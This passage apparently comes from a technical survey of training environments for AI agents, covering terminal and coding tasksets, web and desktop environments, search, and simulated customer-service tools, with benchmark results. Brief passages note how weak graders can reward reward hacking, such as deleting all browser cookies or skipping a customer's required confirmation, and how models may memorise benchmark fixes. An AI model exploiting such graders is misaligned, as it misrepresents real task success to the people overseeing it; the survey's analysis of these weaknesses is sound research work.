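The last stage discards about half of the candidates and leaves 3,255 tasks. It removes many impossible tasks, but also any solvable ones that were too hard for o3. Gandhi and colleagues also acknowledge that their tasks look more like programming-contest problems than the vague requests people make of assistants. The tasks are now easy for stronger models such as Gemini 3 Flash, which solves 92% of them on the first attempt.

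Terminal-Lego builds its tasks from real problems. For *What Makes Interaction Trajectories Effective for Training Terminal Agents?*, Yang, Tao and colleagues (2026) collected about 36,000 questions with accepted answers from StackOverflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. Claude Opus 4.6 turned each one into an instruction, input files, a reference solution, tests and a container definition. It wrote each part with the earlier parts in view, which helps keep them consistent. The pipeline kept about 15,000 tasks whose reference solutions passed their tests inside the container, though the same model wrote both the solutions and the tests. These tasks cover more than 90 technical subjects.

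Ivison, Yin and colleagues (*Tmax*, 2026) designed TMax to cover subjects and difficulty levels evenly. Their generator builds each task by drawing from nine lists, including lists of domains, programming languages, numbers of commands needed and grading methods. Some tasks include an audio file, a video or a compiled program that the agent must inspect with ordinary command-line tools. They skipped the usual check that a strong model can solve each task, because their training software already discards groups of attempts that all fail. A model did review the graders, and judged 76% of them too weak. After repairs and removals, the set went from 14,601 tasks to 13,565.

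Other builders have produced terminal tasksets of similar size. In July, *SETA* (2026) described its 4,500 environments as the largest open collection for terminal training, the same month Prime Intellect listed 14,600 tasks from TMax. *FACET* (2026) has about 6,000 tasks. Its pipeline checks each task with and without the reference solution and allows up to five rounds of repair. *T1* (2026) selected 15,000 tasks whose graders report each check separately, so its trainer can give partial credit, which the original TMax graders do not support.

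The counts for the main collections depend on the version:

| Taskset | Origin of the tasks | Languages | Builders' count | Default in Prime Intellect's release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Gym | Real issues | Python | 2,438 | Not included |
| SWE-rebench V2 | Real issues | 20 languages | 32,079 | 6,275 |
| Scale-SWE | Pull requests, with model-written tests and descriptions | Python | 100,000 in the paper, 20,181 upstream | 17,202 |
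| R2E-Gym | Commits, with model-written descriptions | Python | 4,578 | 4,522 |
| SWE-smith | Injected bugs | Python at first, now eight languages | 50,000 in the paper, 88,130 later | 83,519 |
| Endless Terminals | Generated by a model | Mainly shell commands | 3,255 | Not included |
| Terminal-Lego | StackOverflow questions | Shell commands and others | About 15,000 | About 13,800 |
| TMax | Generated by a model | Shell, Python, C, C++, Rust and Go | 14,601, or 13,565 after repair | 14,600 |

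Prime Intellect's figure for TMax matches the set before repair, so users who want the improved graders should get the tasks from Ivison and colleagues.

### What SWE-bench Verified can still measure

Most training studies in this domain report a score on SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI created by having people screen SWE-bench tasks for fairness. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) reports that 93 professional screeners took part and that the resulting benchmark has 500 tasks. It became the standard test of coding agents, but *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026) reports that the top score in September 2026 was 97% and that the testing company vals.ai has archived the benchmark as saturated.

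OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores on 23 February. Every frontier model it tested could reproduce the original fix, or exact details of the problem, for some of the tasks. *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) reports that OpenAI also examined 138 tasks that its o3 model had failed and found flawed tests in 82 of them (59.4%). A model that scores 97% fails only 15 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, so it must pass at least 67 of those 82. Flawed tests do not reject every correct fix, but they are much easier to pass for a model that remembers the original fix.

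OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, but it also needed major repairs. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) fixed or retired 480 of its tasks (66%). Systems scored between 52.9% and 98.0% on the 51 tasks in V2's Hard split.

SWE-bench Verified is therefore a poor way to rank frontier models but still useful for studying small open-weight ones, which score well below the ceiling. Testing one model before and after training also reduces the contamination problem, because anything the model had already memorized counts in both scores.

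### Gains from supervised fine-tuning

The results from 2024 and 2025 are now mostly of historical interest. A 32-billion-parameter model trained on SWE-Gym solved 20.6% of SWE-bench Verified. *R2E-Gym* reached 34.4% with a model of the same size, and 51% by selecting the best of several attempts.

Two of the clearest fine-tuning results of 2026 used the tasks to collect demonstrations from a stronger model. The scores are percentages of tasks solved:

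| Base model | Tasks and trajectories | Evaluation | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct | 71,498 trajectories from 25,000 Scale-SWE tasks | SWE-bench Verified | 22.0 | 64.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | About 15,000 Terminal-Lego trajectories | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 3.4 | 24.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | About 15,000 Terminal-Lego trajectories | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 2.5 | 11.8 |

DeepSeek-V3.2 generated the demonstrations in all three cases. It scores 73.1% on SWE-bench Verified, and the model trained on Scale-SWE came within ten points of that score.

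These gains depend on the teacher's behavior as well as the tasks. Yang and colleagues collected 8,100 successful trajectories from each of four teachers, all on the same tasks, and trained Qwen3-32B on each set. Claude Opus 4.6 was the strongest teacher on Terminal-Bench 2.0, at 69.4%, but its student scored only 15.5%. The student of DeepSeek-V3.2, the weakest teacher at 39.3%, scored 20.6%. DeepSeek more often inspected a file or folder before changing it, which gave its student a routine to copy. When Yang and colleagues told Claude to do the same, its student improved by about four points.

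A fine-tuning result shows that a taskset can produce good demonstrations. It is weaker evidence that the graders are reliable enough for reinforcement learning, which also rewards attempts that pass the grader without solving the task.

### Gains from reinforcement learning

Gandhi and colleagues trained three small models on Endless Terminals with proximal policy optimization and pass/fail rewards. Qwen2.5-7B rose from 10.7% to 53.3% on held-out tasks from the same generator, but only from 2.2% to 3.4% on the human-written Terminal-Bench 2.0. A version of Qwen3-8B already fine-tuned on terminal work improved more on Terminal-Bench 2.0, from 1.1% to 6.7%.

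Ivison and colleagues got much larger gains from newer base models. They trained Qwen3.5 and Qwen3.6 models on TMax with DPPO, a variant of GRPO, and without any fine-tuning first:

| Base model | Evaluation | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-2B | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 1.9 | 5.3 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 15.5 | 24.6 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 20.5 | 29.6 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | SWE-bench Verified | 46.2 | 55.3 |
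| Qwen3.6-27B | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 43.6 | 43.9 |

The gain on SWE-bench Verified is notable because TMax has no tasks set in large existing repositories. The 27-billion-parameter model's performance hardly changed, so these tasks may do little to improve a model that is already strong. When Ivison and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B before reinforcement learning, using demonstrations from older and weaker teacher models, its scores on an easier terminal benchmark fell. The same data helped the much weaker Qwen3-8B, so whether to begin with fine-tuning depends on how good the base model is.

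The most useful experiment for someone choosing a taskset is their comparison of 13 collections, with the same 9-billion-parameter model and the same training method. These are some of the results on Terminal-Bench 2.1, where the standard errors are between one and two points:

| Training tasks | Number available | Score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 20.5 |
| TerminalTraj | 5,138 | 15.9 |
| LiteCoder | 602 | 22.0 |
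| SETA | 4,567 | 26.5 |
| Terminal-Lego | 15,048 | 26.5 |
| RST | 37,484 | 27.3 |
| SWE-smith | 59,136 | 27.3 |
| Endless Terminals | 2,492 | 28.4 |
| FACET | 6,020 | 28.8 |
| TMax | 13,565 | 29.6 |

TMax has the highest average, but its lead over the next few collections is within the margin of error. Collection size hardly matters in this list. Endless Terminals scored higher than RST even though it has a fifteenth as many tasks. One likely reason is that the runs were too short to use most of a very large collection. Each run had up to 500 steps with eight usable tasks per step, or at most 4,000 tasks. Longer runs might favour the larger collections.

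Easy tasks increase the number of rollouts that training needs. By the end of training, the model was solving so many of the Endless Terminals tasks on every attempt that each step needed seven times the minimum number of rollouts. On TMax, roughly 40% of the sampled tasks produced no successes. Ivison and colleagues estimate that sandboxes for one TMax run cost about $3,150 on a commercial service. The run also used eight nodes of H100 GPUs for one to two days.

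The best open results of 2026 are hard to rank because studies test models differently. Xiaomi's demonstration model, which also began as Qwen3.5-9B, has the highest scores here for its size, with 66.2% on SWE-bench Verified and 52.8% on Terminal-Bench 2.1. But Xiaomi measured the original Qwen model at 60.0% on SWE-bench Verified, while Ivison and colleagues measured it at 46.2% with a simpler harness and a shorter context. Xiaomi's score for the original model is higher than the TMax model's score after training. Gains within a single study are safer to compare. Reinforcement learning added 9.1 points on each benchmark for Ivison and colleagues, and 5.1 points on SWE-bench Verified and 15.7 on Terminal-Bench 2.1 for Xiaomi.

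Among larger models on Terminal-Bench 2.0, Ivison and colleagues list a 122-billion-parameter model from RST's developers at 49.3% and a 35-billion-parameter model from the CalibForge project at 47.6%. They do not give the base models' scores, so it is unclear how much the training tasks contributed to either result. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had already reached 82.0%.

### Why this domain came first

Software engineering has a free public record of problems, solutions and automatic checks, which few other professions have. Badertdinov and colleagues began with 29.5 million pull requests, of which 8.6 million included tests. Developers had written those tests for their own purposes, and permissive licences let other people reuse them.

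Starting a task over also takes few computing resources. Ivison and colleagues needed 32 copies of each task's starting state, or 256 per training step. Containers can supply these copies because each one shares the host computer's operating system and holds only the project and its dependencies. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes the system the Chinese AI company DeepSeek uses for this. One machine can hold up to 3,200 containers because most sit idle while the model decides what to do next. A unit of about 160 machines serves around 3 million sandboxes a day. Tasks that need a graphical display or a complete commercial operating system require full virtual machines, which use more resources than any other sandbox type in the system.

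Language models can also do much of the work of building software environments, since that work is itself programming. Ivison and colleagues had Qwen3.5-9B generate and check 3,100 terminal tasks, then trained the same model on them. Its score on Terminal-Bench 2.1 rose from 20.5% to 27.3%. Setting up a problem is often easier than solving it, so a model can write tasks that it can still learn from.

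### What is still missing

Most public tasks are small. The median SWE-rebench V2 task changes three files and 34 lines, and 90% change at most nine files and 181 lines. TMax's longest tasks take 30 to 60 commands. These tasks don't resemble a months-long team project, where early decisions make later work easier or harder. Ivison and colleagues consider their method a poor fit for large codebases because a model can't easily invent one.

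Few public environments cover design judgement, because tests measure it badly. Two solutions can pass the same tests even though one will be far harder to maintain. Senior SWE-Bench, from the data company Snorkel AI, has tasks that involve investigation and design, with optional rubric grading alongside the tests. Only 50 of the tasks are public, which is too few for training. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026) also uses rubrics, which experts wrote together with the tasks, but it too is a benchmark rather than a training environment. Badertdinov and colleagues hope to add rewards for speed and memory use, which programs can measure automatically.

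Public environments also contain little work that spans several systems. SWE-rebench V2 accepts only projects that fit in a single container, which excludes many that need separate databases, message queues or other services. TMax includes some tasks with several cooperating services, but it generates them from scratch. Senior engineers routinely deal with faults that start in one company system and show up in another, working from incomplete logs and a vague customer complaint, but the large public tasksets contain very few tasks like this.

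## Web browsing, computer use and search environments

A coding agent can do nearly everything by typing commands, and its starting state is a folder of files. An agent that uses a browser or a desktop has to find the right button, click it and respond to whatever appears next. It also needs software to operate, and much of the software people use belongs to companies that don't hand out copies. Environment builders can host their own copies of websites, run real applications inside virtual machines (simulated computers with complete operating systems), or send the agent to live websites.

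### Copies, virtual machines and the live web

*WebArena* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2023) set the pattern for self-hosted copies of websites. It has a shop with about 90,000 products, a forum, a code-hosting site and a shop-management site, all built from open-source software and filled with data from real sites. Each site runs in its own container, and replacing the container with a fresh one restores the original data in a few seconds to a minute. BrowserGym, a common interface to web benchmarks described in *The BrowserGym Ecosystem for Web Agent Research* (2024), runs this reset automatically. *WebHarbor* (2026), a much larger suite, has copies of 153 real websites and resets a site in about seven seconds.

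*OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) provides a desktop environment using virtual machines that run real programs such as Chrome, the Thunderbird email client and the LibreOffice office suite. Restoring a snapshot of the machine's complete state undoes whatever the agent did. AndroidWorld takes a similar approach for phones, using an emulator. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (2026), it varies the details of each task and reads the result from the phone's internal state.

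Training agents on the live web doesn't require building any websites. *WebGym* (Bai, Taymanov and colleagues, 2026) contains 292,092 training tasks on 127,645 real websites. But trainers can't reset a live site, and many sites block agents. When the WebHarbor team tried two live-web benchmarks, bot detection blocked about 38% of the tasks in Online-Mind2Web, and changes to websites had made 22% of those in WebVoyager outdated. Live tasks also rarely involve logging in or buying anything, and trainers can't undo real orders.

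Recording real pages and replaying them is a compromise, but a replay can only return what somebody recorded. *Weblica* (Kar, Bachmann and colleagues, 2026) combines replay with generated sites to get thousands of repeatable environments.

| | Self-hosted copies | Virtual machines and emulators | Live web |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reset | Complete, usually within a minute | Complete, from a snapshot | None |
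| Speed | Fast, because the sites are small and local | Slower, with a whole machine for each attempt | Depends on the site and the connection |
| Realism | Often a good likeness, with functions missing | Real applications, mostly open-source ones | Complete |
| Licence | Open code, but images and designs may belong to the original site | Free for most Linux software, not for Windows | Nothing to copy, but a site may forbid agents |
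| Access | Anyone can download them | Anyone with enough hardware | Blocking, logins and regional limits |

Copies of websites appear to be somewhat easier for agents than the originals. Four agents scored between 4.4 and 18.8 points higher on WebHarbor's copies of the WebVoyager sites than on WebVoyager. *WebHarbor* attributes this to the absence of blocking and outdated tasks, although simpler pages could also explain part of it. The four agents ranked in the same order on both, which suggests that the copies can still be used to compare models, though four agents are too few to be conclusive.

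### A desktop task from screenshot to score

In one OSWorld task, an agent has to delete Amazon's cookies from Chrome. The menu steps below are made up, but the rest follows Xie and colleagues.

1. The environment restores a snapshot of the virtual machine and runs the task's setup commands, for instance to open Chrome.
2. The agent receives the instruction and a screenshot. It can also receive the accessibility tree, a structured text description of the buttons, links and fields on the screen.
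3. The agent replies with a line of code such as `click(300, 540)`, where the numbers are screen coordinates. The virtual machine carries out the click and returns a new screenshot.
4. The agent works through Chrome's settings to the list of stored site data, types "amazon" in the search box and deletes the entries.
5. The agent outputs `DONE`.
6. The grader copies Chrome's cookie data out of the machine and looks for anything from Amazon. If it finds nothing, the score is 1.

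The grader accepts any route to the right result, whichever menus the agent used. However, a script that checks only whether Amazon's cookies are gone would also reward an agent that deleted every cookie in the browser.

WebArena can present a page as text. A button appears as `[1582] Add to Cart`, and the agent presses it with `click [1582]`, which is easier than working out coordinates. WebArena's graders check the results of the agent's actions. When a task asks for a forum post about whether a visitor needs a car in New York, the grader finds the newest post and checks that it is in the right forum and contains the right words.

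### Which ones provide training tasks

The best-known environments in this domain are benchmarks, and small ones. Larger training sets came mostly in 2026.

| Name | Setting | Tasks | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena | Site copies | 812 | Benchmark |
| OSWorld | Virtual machines | 369 on Linux, 43 on Windows | Benchmark |
| OSWorld 2.0 | Virtual machines and 31 self-hosted sites | 108 | Benchmark |
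| AndroidWorld | Phone emulator | 116 | Benchmark |
| WebVoyager | Live web | 643 | Benchmark |
| Online-Mind2Web | Live web | 300 | Benchmark |
| WebGym | Live web | 292,092 | Training |
| CUA-Gym | Virtual machines and mock sites | 32,112 | Training |
| WebAnything | Site copies | 12,984 | Training |
| WebHarbor | Site copies | 3,518 | Training (2,288) and testing (306) |

Researchers have also trained agents on benchmarks meant for testing. *Scaling Agent Learning via Experience Synthesis* (2025) follows a common split of WebArena, with 647 tasks for training and 165 for testing. *UI-Voyager* (2026) uses more than 7,000 training tasks made by changing the details and starting conditions of AndroidWorld's tasks. Both are sensible uses of scarce material, but they make the benchmarks less reliable as tests. WebArena's 812 tasks come from only 241 templates, so many test tasks probably closely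 resemble training tasks. AndroidWorld's variations have the same problem.

AndroidWorld is also nearing saturation. *Do Multi-Agents Dream of Electric Screens?* (2026) reports a system that completes all of its tasks. On OSWorld-Verified, a repaired version of OSWorld, Claude Opus 4.8 had reached 83.5% by June, according to *OSWorld 2.0* (2026). The same model completed only 20.6% of the tasks in OSWorld 2.0 itself, which take a skilled person a median of 1.6 hours. The benchmark's builders tried having a language model propose tasks, but the proposals tended to string unrelated operations together and leave openings for reward hacking. Trained annotators produced about 90% of the final set. Long tasks of this quality would be valuable for training, but the benchmark has only 108, which is far too few for that purpose.

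WebGym's total greatly overstates its number of distinct, usable tasks. Bai and colleagues merged ten existing collections, had GPT-4o write a rubric for each task, and split harder tasks into easier ones. One collection of synthetic tasks on just 13 sites supplied 128,499 of the original tasks. The merged set also includes tasks from benchmarks such as Online-Mind2Web, so those benchmarks would no longer be fair tests of an agent trained on all of it. For *OpenWebRL*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) removed tasks that overlapped with benchmarks, subtasks split from harder tasks, tasks on unstable sites, and near-duplicates. They kept about 2,200 tasks for reinforcement learning, less than 1% of the total.

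### How builders make copies and tasks

*CUA-Gym* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) is the largest open set of computer-use tasks with programmatic graders. It was built with coding agents and covers 16 desktop applications and 94 mock web applications. Two agents work on each task. The first sets up two virtual machines, one in the starting state and one with the task already done. The second writes the grader after seeing the instruction and both machines, but not the first agent's scripts, which discourages graders that merely repeat the construction steps. The two agents revise their work until the grader can distinguish the two machines. Other models then vote on the task's quality, and a strong model attempts it to confirm that it is solvable.

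The mock applications avoid the reset problem by keeping separate data for each session, so one mail application can give one agent an empty inbox and another a large backlog at the same time. But they leave out much of what makes real software awkward, including login procedures, slow connections, links to other companies' services and rare server failures.

Building WebHarbor's copies of websites took 57 volunteers about five months. They guided coding agents and checked the results in two or three review rounds per site, each lasting one to two hours. In a pilot of 26 sites, the agents' work had visual defects on 13 and broken or shallow interactions on 14.

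*WebAnything* (Xie, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that copies websites without volunteers. It explores a site, builds a copy and has a separate agent compare the copy with recorded evidence. It produced 244 sites, at a mean model cost of $2.63 for the 84 sites with records. On five sites that WebHarbor had also copied, human judges found WebAnything's pages closer to the originals in 12 of 14 comparisons and tied in the other two. However, WebAnything passed 63.3% of the functional tests, while WebHarbor passed 76.7%. Other things being equal, I would favour function over looks for training, because an agent can learn to book a hotel from a page in the wrong font but not from one whose booking button does nothing.

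### Gains from training

These are the main open reinforcement learning results. Scores are percentages of tasks solved, and "before" is the model's score without any fine-tuning.

| Environment | Training tasks | Base model | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGym | Up to 292,092, live | Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct | 1,167 tasks on unseen sites | 26.2 | 42.9 |
| OpenWebRL | About 2,200, live | Qwen3-VL-4B-Thinking | Online-Mind2Web | 32.0 | 67.0 |
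| OpenWebRL | About 2,200, live | Qwen3-VL-4B-Thinking | WebVoyager | 52.6 | 74.1 |
| WebHarbor | 2,288, copies | Qwen3-VL-4B-Thinking | Online-Mind2Web | 32.0 | 70.4 |
| WebHarbor | 2,288, copies | Qwen3-VL-4B-Thinking | WebVoyager | 52.6 | 81.2 |
| CUA-Gym | 10,858, desktop and mock sites | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | OSWorld-Verified | 54.5 | 62.1 |
| CUA-Gym | 10,858, desktop and mock sites | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | WebArena | 40.8 | 44.5 |
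| CUA-Gym | 10,858, desktop and mock sites | Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | OSWorld-Verified | 62.2 | 72.6 |
| CUA-Gym | 10,858, desktop and mock sites | Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | WebArena | 54.0 | 56.0 |

The OpenWebRL and WebHarbor rows come close to a controlled comparison of live sites with copies. Both runs started from the same model, which Yang and colleagues had fine-tuned on 412 demonstrations. That model scored 47.0% on Online-Mind2Web and 60.2% on WebVoyager. Both runs used the same training method and harness, and a similar number of tasks. The agent trained on copies did better on live sites than the agent trained on live sites.

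That result is striking, but there are reasons for caution. The OpenWebRL scores come from the earlier paper, and live sites may have changed since. WebHarbor's training set also includes copies of most of the sites in Online-Mind2Web, though none of its tasks. On WebArena, which neither run had trained on, the WebHarbor agent scored 28.8%, up from 26.1% for the fine-tuned model, a gain of about six tasks out of 226. The live-web agent fell to 20.4%.

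On WebHarbor's own test set, the size of the agent's gain depended on the scoring method. A model judge scored the agent at 41.5%, up from 35.5% after fine-tuning, while scripts that inspected the final state and answer scored it at 30.0%, up from 29.1%. The training reward also came from a model judge, so the agent may have partly learned to give answers that judges accept. Copies look like a reasonable substitute for live sites, but results from one 4-billion-parameter model are not enough to show that they are better.

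CUA-Gym's gains on OSWorld-Verified appear to come from reinforcement learning, since the smaller model scored only about 53% after fine-tuning. WebArena is a stricter test of transfer because its sites are not among the training applications, and the gains there are much smaller. Wang and colleagues ran each of the largest experiments only once. They also argue that a wider range of applications helps in ways that more demonstrations cannot, but their experiment doesn't settle this. It compared 10 environments with 80 at 3,000 demonstrations, then doubled the demonstrations only for the 80, which helped more.

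The evidence for WebAnything comes only from supervised fine-tuning. Xie and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B on 5,856 recorded trajectories from WebAnything's sites, and the model's score rose by 9.9 points on REAL, a benchmark of copied websites, and by 13.3 points on WebArena-Verified. ByteDance's UI-TARS-2 improved from 64.6% to 73.3% on AndroidWorld, a phone benchmark, after reinforcement learning, but Yang and colleagues list its weights, data and code as unreleased. *MintAct* (2026) describes training on about 16,300 tasks across 3,348 generated mobile and desktop environments, with a language model as the grader.

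### Search

A search agent usually sends queries to a tool and reads the text that comes back, so it has few kinds of action to choose from. Prime Intellect's search tasksets mostly supply only questions and a grader, and leave the search tool to the harness. This makes them easy to publish and reuse, which helps explain why there are so many of them.

WideSeek has 44,632 questions that require the agent to gather many facts at once. In one of its three sets, the agent must answer with a full table, and the grader scores the cells by F1, which combines precision and recall. If the correct table has 30 cells and the agent fills in 24, 18 of them correctly, precision is 18/24 = 0.75, recall is 18/30 = 0.6, and F1 is 2 × 0.75 × 0.6 / (0.75 + 0.6) ≈ 0.67. The agent learns nothing from a group of attempts that all get the same score, and such ties are less likely when partly correct tables earn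 different scores.

PaperSearchQA is the largest of the search tasksets but covers only biomedical research. A model judges each reply against a list of acceptable answers.

BrowseComp-Plus, a benchmark, is much smaller. Its built-in search tool uses BM25, a standard formula that ranks documents by the query words they contain and gives rare words more weight. The formula and the 100,195 documents never change, so the same query always returns the same list.

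A live search engine doesn't guarantee the same results for the same query, and this matters even within a single training step. Suppose eight attempts send the same query, but the page with the answer loads for only three of them. Those three succeed, and the trainer reinforces their actions over the others' even though all eight searched equally well. With a fixed collection of documents, the variation between attempts comes mainly from the model and the judge.

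Fixed documents also make failures easier to diagnose. BrowseComp-Plus reports how much of the known evidence the agent found as well as whether its answer was right, which separates bad searching from bad reasoning. However, training only on a fixed collection is less realistic, because the agent never encounters dead links or pages that have recently changed.

### Why applications are scarcer than code

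CUA-Gym is a large collection for computer use, with 110 environments, but the software taskset SWE-rebench V2 draws on 3,617 repositories. Much of the difference arises because public repositories often come with permission to copy them, while commercial applications usually don't. OSWorld therefore relies mainly on free Linux programs, and users must activate Windows themselves to run its 43 Windows tasks. *Windows Agent Arena* (2024) does offer tasks on real Windows, which it describes as having 73% of the desktop market, but it is a benchmark, designed to test agents rather than train them.

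A builder can copy a web application without its code, but sees only what the browser shows and has to guess how the server behaves. A lab researcher told Barber and Denain that most clones are hastily generated, buggy and useless for training. Even a good copy may carry legal risk. WebHarbor includes about 202,000 image files, some downloaded from the original sites, and its paper warns that other people may hold rights in them.

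The companies that own the software could build the best environments, since they know how it works. Barber and Denain describe partnerships between such companies and AI labs, but these don't necessarily produce anything public. Other companies resist agents. Amazon has blocked most agents from its site and sued Perplexity over its shopping agent.

Hardware is the remaining obstacle. One of DeepSeek's machines can hold 3,200 containers, whereas *What Memory Do GUI Agents Really Need?* (2026) describes spreading 128 virtual Android devices over several servers. *GUI-GENESIS* (2026) estimates that training on real applications takes 1 to 10 million steps, often at more than a second each. It also estimates that 100 cloud machines cost about $24,000 a day. At two seconds a step, 10 million steps would take about 230 days on one machine, or 2.3 days and $55,000 on a hundred. A large company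 can afford that for one run, but few university groups could afford to repeat it for every experiment.

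## Tool-use and office-work environments

An agent can learn to handle refunds without a copy of the shop's website, because much office software accepts commands from other programs. The agent can look up an order by calling one function and refund it by calling another. In environments built this way, the state is a database and the actions are functions, usually called tools, that read or change it. The grader compares the final records with the correct ones, a method called database end-state grading.

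### A retail return, from policy to reward

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) set the pattern by simulating customer service for a shop and an airline. The shop has 500 customers, 50 types of product and 1,000 orders. In one task, a customer named Mei Davis wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. A language model plays Davis, following instructions that the agent can't see. If only one request is possible, Davis wants whichever saves more money, and wants to know both amounts.

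The agent has a written policy to follow. The retail policy printed in Barres, Dong and colleagues (2025), *τ²-Bench*, a successor to τ-bench, has these rules for returns:

- Identify the customer by email address, or by name and zip code.
- Check that the order has arrived.
- Refund the original payment method or an existing gift card.
- List the details and get an explicit yes before changing anything.

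The shop also allows only one return or exchange per delivered order, so Davis can't have both. The conversation differs from one attempt to the next, but a successful one could go like this:

1. Davis makes both requests. The agent asks for a name and zip code and looks up the account.
2. The agent retrieves the order, sees that it has arrived, and looks up the prices of other beds and chairs.
3. The agent explains that only one request is possible. Returning the bottle would save $54.04, and the exchange would save $41.64.
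4. Davis chooses the return. The agent reads back the order, the item and the card for the refund, and Davis agrees.
5. The agent calls `return_delivered_order_items` with the order number, the item number and the card's identifier.
6. Davis ends the conversation, and the grader runs.

The reward is the product of two checks, each worth 0 or 1:

r = r_action × r_output

The first check passes if the final database is identical to the reference. The second passes if the agent's messages contain "54.04" and "41.64". An agent that makes the right refund but never mentions the second figure scores 0. Skipping the confirmation in step 4 breaks the policy, but the agent still scores 1 because the final database is the same. Yao and colleagues acknowledge this weakness.

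The method also requires instructions that allow only one correct outcome. If Davis had no set preference for where the refund goes, the simulated customer might choose a gift card on one attempt and a credit card on the next, and the grader would reject one of them. To find such ambiguities, Yao and colleagues ran each retail task more than 40 times and inspected the tasks with low success rates.

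### Simulated customers make mistakes

Barres and colleagues had two people review each of 50 retail conversations for errors by the simulated customer. They found errors in 20, and in six of those the error made the task impossible. During training, an agent that did everything right in those six conversations would still get a reward of zero.

τ²-bench adds a telecom company where the customer has tools too. In one task the customer's phone has no service because airplane mode is on and the SIM card is loose. The agent can't touch the phone, so it has to talk the customer through both repairs. The model playing the customer operates a simulated phone and reports what it shows, which leaves less room for invention. Errors fell to eight in 50 conversations, three of them critical. AutoForge, a system for generating environments, deals with the remaining problem during training by leaving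 out attempts that failed because the simulated customer misbehaved, according to *Environment Scaling for Agentic RL*.

Talking to a customer is a substantial part of the difficulty of the telecom tasks. GPT-4.1's success rate fell by 18 percentage points when it had to guide a customer instead of controlling the phone itself, and o4-mini's fell by 25. Agents can't learn this skill directly in environments without a simulated customer.

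Both benchmarks are public but small. τ²-bench has 115 retail tasks, 50 airline tasks and 114 telecom tasks. The telecom tasks are a sample from 2,285 combinations of the same basic faults, so training on the rest would make the sample a poor test. The older benchmark is also becoming easy for good systems. GPT-4o solved about 61% of its retail tasks in 2024, while *Prompting Policies for Multi-step Reasoning and Tool-Use in Black-box LLMs* (2026) reports 91.3% with learned prompts.

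### Generating an office

Because these environments consist of data and code, a language model can write nearly all of one. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Agent World Model*, generated 1,000 in six steps:

1. Starting from 100 popular website names, a model proposes scenarios such as an online shop or a travel service. Filters keep those that involve changing records and remove near-duplicates.
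2. The model writes ten tasks for each scenario. The agent must be able to complete them with tools alone, and any login has already happened.
3. The model designs a database to support the tasks and fills it with sample records. A task about canceling an order needs an order to cancel.
4. The model specifies the tools and writes their code. The average environment has 35 tools and nearly 2,000 lines of code.
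5. The model writes a check for each task that compares the database before and after the attempt.
6. The pipeline runs each generated part. If something crashes, the model receives the error message and tries again, up to five times.

The model calls cost about $57 per 100 environments. More than 85% of the generated parts ran on the first attempt, although code that runs can still contain mistakes.

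AgentScaler, from Alibaba, starts with tools instead of scenarios. In *Towards General Agentic Intelligence via Environment Scaling*, Fang, Cai and colleagues (2025) collected more than 30,000 tool descriptions and linked tools with similar parameters. A clustering algorithm divided this network into more than 1,000 domains, each with its own database. To create a task, the system follows links to build a sequence of tools, runs it, and writes a customer request that would require that sequence. The database records after the run define the task's correct end state.

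*EnvScaler* (Song, Chang and colleagues, 2026) derives 191 environments from existing collections of tasks. One model tests each environment with 100 valid and invalid tool calls, and another inspects the code and the results. The pipeline discards environments that behave correctly less than 85% of the time. A model then writes tasks to suit the starting records and a checklist of conditions for each task. An agent that meets three of four conditions gets a reward of 0.75.

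The general-agent environment, described in Prime Intellect's *General Agent* (2026), also controls task difficulty. A model writes an easy task with a reference solution, which must turn the grader's result from fail to pass. The model then writes up to four harder versions, and GPT-5-mini attempts each 20 times. The pipeline accepts a version only if the success rate falls within a target range, such as 20% to 40% for the fourth of the five levels.

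| System | Size | Grader | Public environments |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentScaler | Over 1,000 domains and 30,000 tools | Final records, or exact tool calls if the task changes nothing | No |
| EnvScaler | 191 environments, about 7,000 tasks | Share of conditions met in the final records | Yes |
| Agent World Model | 1,000 environments, 10,000 tasks, 35,062 tools | Comparison of records, followed by a model's verdict | Yes |
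| general-agent | 1,040 domains, 4,504 tasks, 8,159 tools | Code that checks the final records | Yes |

Agent World Model's grader combines code with a model's judgment. It worked better than code alone in Wang and colleagues' own comparison, although it looks less objective than the others. They trained Qwen3-8B with three different graders and tested it on τ²-bench, where it had scored 26.4% before training. Grading by a model that read only the agent's actions produced no gain. Code alone raised the score to 29.6%, and the combination raised it to 33.5%. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to faults in the generated environments, which can make code reject good work.

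Such faults are common. Two models examined 100 environments from Agent World Model and found bugs in 74% and 83% of them, though many affected only unusual inputs. They judged that bugs blocked 11.5% to 14% of the tasks, compared with 47% to 57% in EnvScaler. Those figures come from the developers of a competing system and rely on models to find the bugs. Song and colleagues also used a model to rate their environments, which scored highly for correctness.

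### Results on tests built by other people

Every system improved its models on at least one benchmark from outside the project. BFCL tests whether a model calls functions correctly. MCP-Universe and MCP-Atlas use real tool servers. Scores are percentages.

| System | Base model | Training | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentScaler | Qwen3-Thinking-30B-A3B | Fine-tuning | τ²-bench retail | 58.8 | 70.2 |
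| AgentScaler | Qwen3-Thinking-30B-A3B | Fine-tuning | τ²-bench telecom | 26.3 | 55.3 |
| EnvScaler | Qwen3-8B | Fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | τ-bench | 38.2 | 44.8 |
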